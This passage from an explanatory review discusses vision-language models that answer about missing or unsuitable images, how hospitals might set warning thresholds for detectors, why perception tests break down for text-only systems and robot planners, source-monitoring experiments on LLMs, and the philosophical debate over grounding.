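Developers can also train the model itself to notice unsuitable images. Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training never shows a model what to do with such an image, so it answers as if it had the one the question implies. Their remedy, which they call support completion, adds the missing cases. Each training question appears with its valid image *v* and with three unsuitable ones: a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. For one question *q* with the correct answer *a*, the loss is

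$$\frac{1}{4}\Big[-\log p(a\mid q,v)\;-\!\!\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{unsuitable}}\!\!\log p(d_u\mid q,u)\Big]$$

where *d<sub>u</sub>* is a reply that declines to answer because of image *u*. The wording of the question stays the same, so only the image can tell the model whether to answer.

In an earlier training stage, the part of the model that converts image vectors into image tokens learns to match each question with its correct image. Ahmed and colleagues prove that one form of this matching rules out models that ignore the image. But when they trained a model with that form, its mirage rate stayed near the original level, so they used a different form. The experimental results therefore support the full method more than the proof does.

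Across 15 training runs on 10 base models, the share of unsuitable images that led to a mirage fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in the training, it fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's. Training on general refusals didn't have the same effect, so the improvement seems to come from training on unsuitable images.

Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind, as in the earlier comparison of training images. TC-LIA is also weakest on these cases. The false-abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four training runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, so a hospital can't rely on a method's published rate and has to measure the rate for the exact version it will use.

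### How many warnings are right

Suppose a hospital sends an assistant 10,000 requests, each meant to include one film, and 2% of the films go missing. The upload software replaces each missing film with another picture, so counting attachments doesn't reveal the problem. A detector catches 90% of these cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of the valid films. It gives 180 correct warnings about the 200 missing films and 980 false ones about the other 9,800. Only 180 of the 1,160 warnings, about 16%, are right.

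In general, if π is the share of films that are missing, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of warnings that are right} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

At the same detection rate, the detector would have to give false alarms for only about 1.8% of valid films for half of its warnings to be right.

The published results for TC-LIA and its alternatives look very different at this base rate. Miah and colleagues also asked each VLM to state whether the image was related to the question, unrelated or blank before answering. This question concerns the picture rather than the source of the model's answer, so it avoids some of the problems with self-reports. They then combined the VLM's label with TC-LIA, the pixel statistics and an estimate of the image type. The table applies their results to the hospital, assuming that each method detects the substituted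 pictures as often as it detected unsuitable images in the benchmark. The false-alarm rates are the highest that the methods' accuracy figures allow, so the last column shows the lowest possible share.

| Method | Unsuitable images caught | Valid images rejected, at most | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC-LIA alone | 90.0% | 36.0% | 180 | 3,528 | 5% |
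| Combined method with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 91.5% | 20.8% | 183 | 2,038 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B's own label | 86.8% | 5.6% | 174 | 549 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8's own label | 84.7% | 2.8% | 169 | 274 | 38% |

The combined method catches the most missing films, and it had the lowest mirage rate of the four methods on the benchmark. But at the hospital, it catches only 14 more missing films than Claude Opus 4.8's own label and gives over seven times as many false warnings. A detector that flags images readily does better on the benchmark, where three-quarters of the images are unsuitable, than at the hospital, where 98% of the films are valid. However, a VLM's own label is useful only if the VLM is good enough, and BLIP-2, an older model, let every unsuitable image through.

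A log that tracks each file all the way to the model would catch all 200 missing films with almost no false alarms. The other methods would then have to find rarer faults. If 20 of the remaining 9,800 requests contained another patient's film, a detector that still caught 90% of faults and wrongly flagged 10% of sound requests would give 18 correct warnings and 978 false ones. TC-LIA would probably do worse, because it can hardly distinguish one patient's chest X-ray from another's.

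### Where to set the threshold in medicine

Most detectors produce a score, and the hospital chooses how high it must be to trigger a warning. If a missed mirage costs *M* and a false warning costs *F*, a warning is worthwhile when the probability *p* of a mirage satisfies

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed mirage does 20 times as much harm as a false warning, the hospital should warn whenever the probability of a mirage exceeds about 5%, even though most of its warnings could then be false.

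Whether a more sensitive threshold is worthwhile depends on how many extra cases it catches and how much work the extra false warnings create. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold, raising the detection rate from 90% to 95% and the false warning rate from 10% to 20%. It catches 10 more missing films and gives 980 more false warnings, or 98 for each extra missing film caught. If a doctor can dismiss a false warning in ten seconds by opening the film, that adds about 16 minutes of work per extra catch. If every warning sends the patient for another X-ray, the same threshold would be hard to defend.

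The harm from a missed mirage depends on how the report is used. If radiologists read every film themselves, they will often catch an invented report, so a higher threshold is reasonable. If the assistant decides which films nobody else will read, an invented "clear lungs" could leave pneumonia untreated, so the threshold should be lower. But doctors who find that five out of six warnings are false may start to dismiss them all, which would make the detector's real benefit smaller than the calculation suggests.

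The hospital can also add a note asking the doctor to open the film when a score is moderately suspicious, and withhold the report only when the score is very suspicious. A note is less disruptive than withholding the report, so it can have a lower threshold.

To choose these thresholds, the hospital can run the detector on its own past films and on questions deliberately paired with the wrong patient's film. It should count false alarms separately for different groups of patients. Bedside X-rays often show the sickest patients and are often less sharp, and at least one model that Ahmed and colleagues trained to decline did so much more often when they blurred valid images. An acceptable average false-alarm rate could therefore hide frequent refusals for the patients who most need a quick answer.

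## Why the tests fail for systems without perception

A chat assistant that accepts only text can still describe the view from a window, and a household robot may plan from a typed list of objects instead of a picture. The tests described so far assume that a camera, microphone or file supplies input the tester can remove or change. Without such input, some tests give no result, and others give a result that can be mistaken for evidence of perception.

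### Three ways to lack perception

The tests work differently on three kinds of system, though all three can produce the same sentence about a lamp. The first has no sensor, like a language model that accepts only text. The second has a disconnected sensor, like a vision-language model after a failed upload. The third receives the scene as text that a person or another program wrote, such as "cup on table, lamp off".

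| Test | No sensor | Disconnected sensor | Scene supplied as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the image | There is no image to omit | The image is already missing | The tester can omit the description |
| Compare benchmark scores | Only the score without images exists | The scores match until someone restores the connection | The tester can compare scores with and without the description |
| Change the image | The change never reaches the model | The change never reaches the model | Editing the description tests reading, and changing the scene also tests whatever writes the description |
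| Probe activations | A probe finds only what the text implies | A probe finds only what the text implies | A probe can show whether the model took in the description |
| Patch activations | No run with an image exists to copy from | A run with a working connection can be the donor | The tester can copy between runs with different descriptions |
| Move objects near a robot | The plan stays the same | The plan stays the same | The plan changes only if the description does |
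| Ask about sources | "I can't see" is always true | "I can't see" is true until the connection returns | "I saw a cup" is false of the language model, even if a camera recorded one |
| Check single answers | A log shows that no image channel exists | A log shows where the file was lost | Software can compare the answer with the description |

### When there is nothing to compare

The mirage score divides by a model's accuracy with images. A text-only model has no such accuracy, so its score is undefined. *G* is also undefined because it compares a model's answers for two different images.

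Removing the image can show that a model's answers aren't based on it, as Asadi and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't show where the fault lies. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 X-ray questions to a VLM and the software silently drops every image file. The model scores 52% whether or not the tester attaches the images, which gives a mirage score of 1. A model that received every X-ray and ignored it would get the same mirage score, but it would need retraining, while the dropped files need a software repair. A tester who gets identical results should therefore check what reached the model before judging it.

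### When text carries the answer

A text-only model can also pass a test of perception. The language model that outscored radiologists on ReXVQA relied on the wording of the questions, and a file name or caption can reveal even more. Suppose an application sends a text-only model a photograph it can't open, along with the caption "a blue banana on a table". When asked the banana's colour, the model answers "blue", as a system that reads colours from pictures would.

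Whether that answer is grounded depends on where the caption came from. If a captioning program produced it from the current photograph, the application used the picture, although the language model received only a sentence. If the photographer typed it last year, the answer would still be "blue" after someone replaced the photograph. The tester can tell these cases apart by swapping the photograph and letting the application run as usual. If the caption stays the same, no information about the new photograph reaches the model.

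Probes can mislead in a similar way. If a model is given the text "a blue banana", a probe may well detect "blue" in its activations, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model processed an image.

### "I can't see an image" as a learned phrase

When a VLM replies that it can't see an image, it may have detected that its input contains no image tokens, or it may have learned that this reply often follows certain questions. These explanations overlap, since a model can learn in training to give the reply only when the tokens are missing. The reply must depend on whether image tokens are present to count as evidence that the model detected their absence.

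A text-only model never has image input, so training can't connect the sentence "I can't see images" with whether the model has image input. The sentence is true every time, but it would be equally true if the model produced it whenever a question contained the word "picture".

The closest evidence about VLMs comes from Phantom-0, where mirage rates rose when Asadi and colleagues told the models to rely on visual evidence. The images were missing with or without that instruction, so a reply that depended only on the image channel wouldn't have changed. But the instruction may have overridden the models' detection of the missing images, so the result doesn't show that the sentence is only a habit.

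With a VLM, the tester can run the same questions with their images attached to see whether the phrase still appears. With a text-only model, the tester can change only the wording, for example by falsely stating that a photograph is attached. If the model then describes the photograph, its earlier denials depended on the wording.

### Robot planners that read a list of objects

Some robots divide the work between a program that describes the scene and a language model that plans from the description. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, tested 12 models as planners for simulated household tasks. Each model received an instruction and a list of objects with their states, and had to write the goal in a formal notation, such as "soap inside washing machine". The researchers made the instruction and the list disagree in four ways:

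- **Distractor injection.** The instruction mentions an object that isn't on the list, such as a printer to avoid while shelving books.
- **Object removal.** The list lacks something the task requires, such as the books.
- **Synonym substitution.** The list contains "pail" where the instruction has "bucket".
- **Scene–task contradiction.** The list comes from an unrelated scene and contains nothing the task requires.

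The table shows what share of the objects in some models' goals were missing from the list. The results come from VirtualHome, one of two simulators.

| Model | Original prompts | Distractor | Removal | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 16.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
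| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

Rates were generally lower in the other simulator, BEHAVIOR, but on the contradictions they still varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash named no absent objects in those tests, while Gemma-2-9B's rate was 73.1%.

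The planners that made these errors observed nothing, although Chakraborty and colleagues describe the errors as failures to ground instructions in the "observed physical environment". The paper's diagram shows a scene parser turning camera images into text, but the experiments edited the text directly. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the underlying benchmark, which tests the planner separately and gives it the relevant objects and their initial states in words. HEAL therefore tests whether a model reads a description faithfully and declines when the task is impossible.

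Poor vision can't explain why a model keeps mentioning missing objects after being told in plain words that they aren't there. In one follow-up, after a model had named missing objects, the researchers told it which objects the scene didn't contain and asked for a correction. Under contradiction, Llama-3-8B mentioned 66% of the missing objects at first and 25% after the correction. For Qwen-14B, the share fell from 71% to 42%.

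The rates also combine different errors. Claude's highest rate comes from calling a listed pail a "bucket", which could stop a robot's software from finding it but isn't an invention. Including "don't touch the printer" in the goal follows the user's request and does no harm if there is no printer.

Some models even included an object after identifying it as missing from the list. In one reasoning trace, a small model wrote that the washing machine wasn't listed but treated it as "implied" by the laundry. The inference isn't absurd, because a list of relevant objects may not include everything in the room, but it is a poor basis for a robot's plan. Telling the models that the list is complete would show how many errors come from assuming that unlisted objects are present. More reasoning may encourage that assumption, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate under contradiction was 36.0% with extended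 reasoning and 18.4% without.

A goal can also contain only listed objects and still be wrong. When told to pick up a cat that wasn't on the list, one model chose a pair of trousers. Under contradiction, 74% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's goals with no unlisted objects were refusals or empty plans, the correct response, compared with 17% of Mistral Large's.

Chakraborty and colleagues did use pictures in one small experiment, where three VLMs received the scene as an image, as text or as both. The models mentioned 32 to 47% of the distractors with the image, 30 to 41% with the text, and 24 to 36% with both. Since most of the errors remained when the objects were listed in words, trouble reading the picture probably caused only a small part of them. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with the other three edits because they would have had to change the simulated scenes.

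A complete robot also depends on its parser. If the parser misses the washing machine, a planner that follows the parser's list will reject a task that is possible, while one that assumes there must be a washing machine will be right by luck. Because editing the list tests only the planner, a test of the whole robot has to remove the machine itself from in front of the camera.

### Telling the user's words from the model's own

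People sometimes confuse what they perceived with what they imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) looks for a similar confusion in six versions of Gemma and Llama models. In half the trials, a model received two words and had to copy the second. In the rest, it received one word and had to supply a partner. The model then had to classify the second word as external or internal. The paper calls external words "perceived", but the model had only read them in the prompt.

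In the first experiment, where the question came straight after the word or in the same message, every model correctly identified 100% of its own words. This didn't require remembering having produced them, because the conversation still contained the incomplete pair and the model's answer, so the model could work out the source by reading. A model that always answered "internal" would also score 100% on these words, and the models showed a bias towards that answer. When the steps came in separate messages, the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, recognised only 47.9% of supplied words as external, so its average over both kinds of word was about 74%.

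The models also miscopied some supplied words, which the paper calls "reading hallucinations". Gemma 3 12B did this in 63.2% of trials when all the steps were in one message, and in 10.4% when they were separate. Miscopying was the strongest predictor of naming the wrong source. But if the user supplies "nurse" and the model writes "hospital", the model produced "hospital" itself, so "internal" is arguably the right answer for that word. The important error is the miscopying, which a tester can detect by comparing the supplied word with the one the model wrote.

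In the second experiment, the models worked through a whole block of words before being asked about sources. Without feedback, they now classified 76.3% of supplied words correctly and only 38.5% of their own. Most of this reversal reflects a bias toward answering "external", since the two rates average only 57%. One version of Gemma 3 27B classified all its own words as external in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 70B was the main exception and distinguished the sources fairly well.

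Feedback on each answer made the two rates almost equal, at about 57% each, but did not change the average. It had opposite effects on different models, which the average does not show. Llama 3.3 70B became more accurate on the shorter lists, although its confidence became a less reliable sign of whether it was right. Gemma 3 12B began to reverse its answers systematically.

Ranjan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the delay, and connect this explanation to the theory that people use perceptual detail to identify a source. But a word supplied in a prompt has no more perceptual detail than a generated one, since the model reads both as tokens. The reversal may also have a technical cause. The researchers left the limit on conversation length at the software's default. If some conversations exceeded it, the software may have dropped the earliest words, and the models couldn't have looked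 up where those words came from. The study is still useful for assistants that hold long conversations, because a model that mistakes its own error for something the user told it may build on that error.

### Whether text can connect words to the world

These tests treat text as an input like any other. Philosophers have long disputed whether text alone can give a system's words or internal states any meaning. In 1990, Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* recounts his example of trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad had in mind programs that manipulate symbols by rule, and he thought combining such a program with a neural network could solve the problem.

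Emily Bender and Alexander Koller extended the argument to language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. When the other is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never encountered bears or sticks. Bender and Koller hold that meaning links language to something outside it, so a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning.

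The prediction that a model will fail applies less well to current models, because their training text contains plenty of advice about bears. But giving good advice doesn't refute the argument, since a model could assemble it from other people's descriptions. The argument's strongest point is that nothing in the text shows the model which things the words stand for.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend the opposite view in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask only whether a model's internal states can represent things in the world, not whether the model understands them. In their view, a state that represents a thing must carry information about it, possibly through a long causal chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information contributed to success.

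Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions. People write about a world they perceive, so their text carries information about it. This connection to the world is indirect, but most people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, its success depends on the facts, so training can favour internal states that track them. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to models trained only on the moves of a board game, which can develop internal states that track the board and affect the models' output.

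Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, challenges the condition about selection. A frog that strikes at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so it suffers directly from its error. A language model's training instead rewards answers that human raters approve. In his view, the model is connected to the world only through the raters. This objection is serious for training on human ratings, because a convincing falsehood can get a high rating. It is weaker for training that rewards a model when its program runs correctly, since no rater has to approve the result.

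Other critics doubt that the conditions establish much. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. A reader commenting on the authors' blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour. If such a controller represents the world too, the conclusion about language models is less remarkable than it seems.

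Cojocariu also argues that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from great skill with language. If he is right, the tests here can't settle that dispute, but they concern a narrower question. Even if the word "fire" in a text-only model really does refer to fire, the model has no information about whether this kitchen is on fire now. Text can sometimes supply such information. In the board game, a full record of the moves determines where every piece is, so a model that reads it can work out the present position, but a request to tidy the kitchen doesn't determine where the cups are.

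### What testers can still check

Testers can measure how faithfully a model uses a document by treating the document as the input. If a referral note mentions fluid in the left lung, they can ask the model which lung is affected, then ask again after removing the note, after changing "left" to "right", and after changing only an irrelevant detail. They can also supply another patient's note, and the model should reply that it concerns someone else. A model that passes has based its answers on the note, but the note may be wrong about the patient.

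As the WhatIfVis results showed, testers can't take faithful reading for granted even when the evidence is a single sentence.

Claims about the present time, place or surroundings need a separate test. Asadi and colleagues found invented dates and locations among the details in mirages, and a text-only model can invent them too. A tester can ask for the time in new conversations that differ only in what the prompt contains.

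| What the prompt contains | Supported reply | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the time | The model can't tell | It states a time |
| "The time is 14:10" | 14:10 | It claims it can't know the time |
| "The time is 03:25" | 03:25 | It gives a more usual hour |

A model that claims not to know the time when the prompt contains it is probably repeating a learned phrase. The same test works for questions about the user's city or whether a lamp is on. The tester should count unsupported claims as failures even when they are true, because a model that always assumes it is daytime will be right about half the time.

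The tester also needs to see everything the model receives. Many products put the date in the system prompt or let the model check a clock, in which case it can answer correctly without guessing. Supplied information can go out of date during a conversation. If the prompt gave the time as 14:10 and the user asks again an hour later, a model that answers "14:10" repeats its prompt accurately but gets the current time wrong. It only has grounds to say that it was 14:10 when the conversation began.
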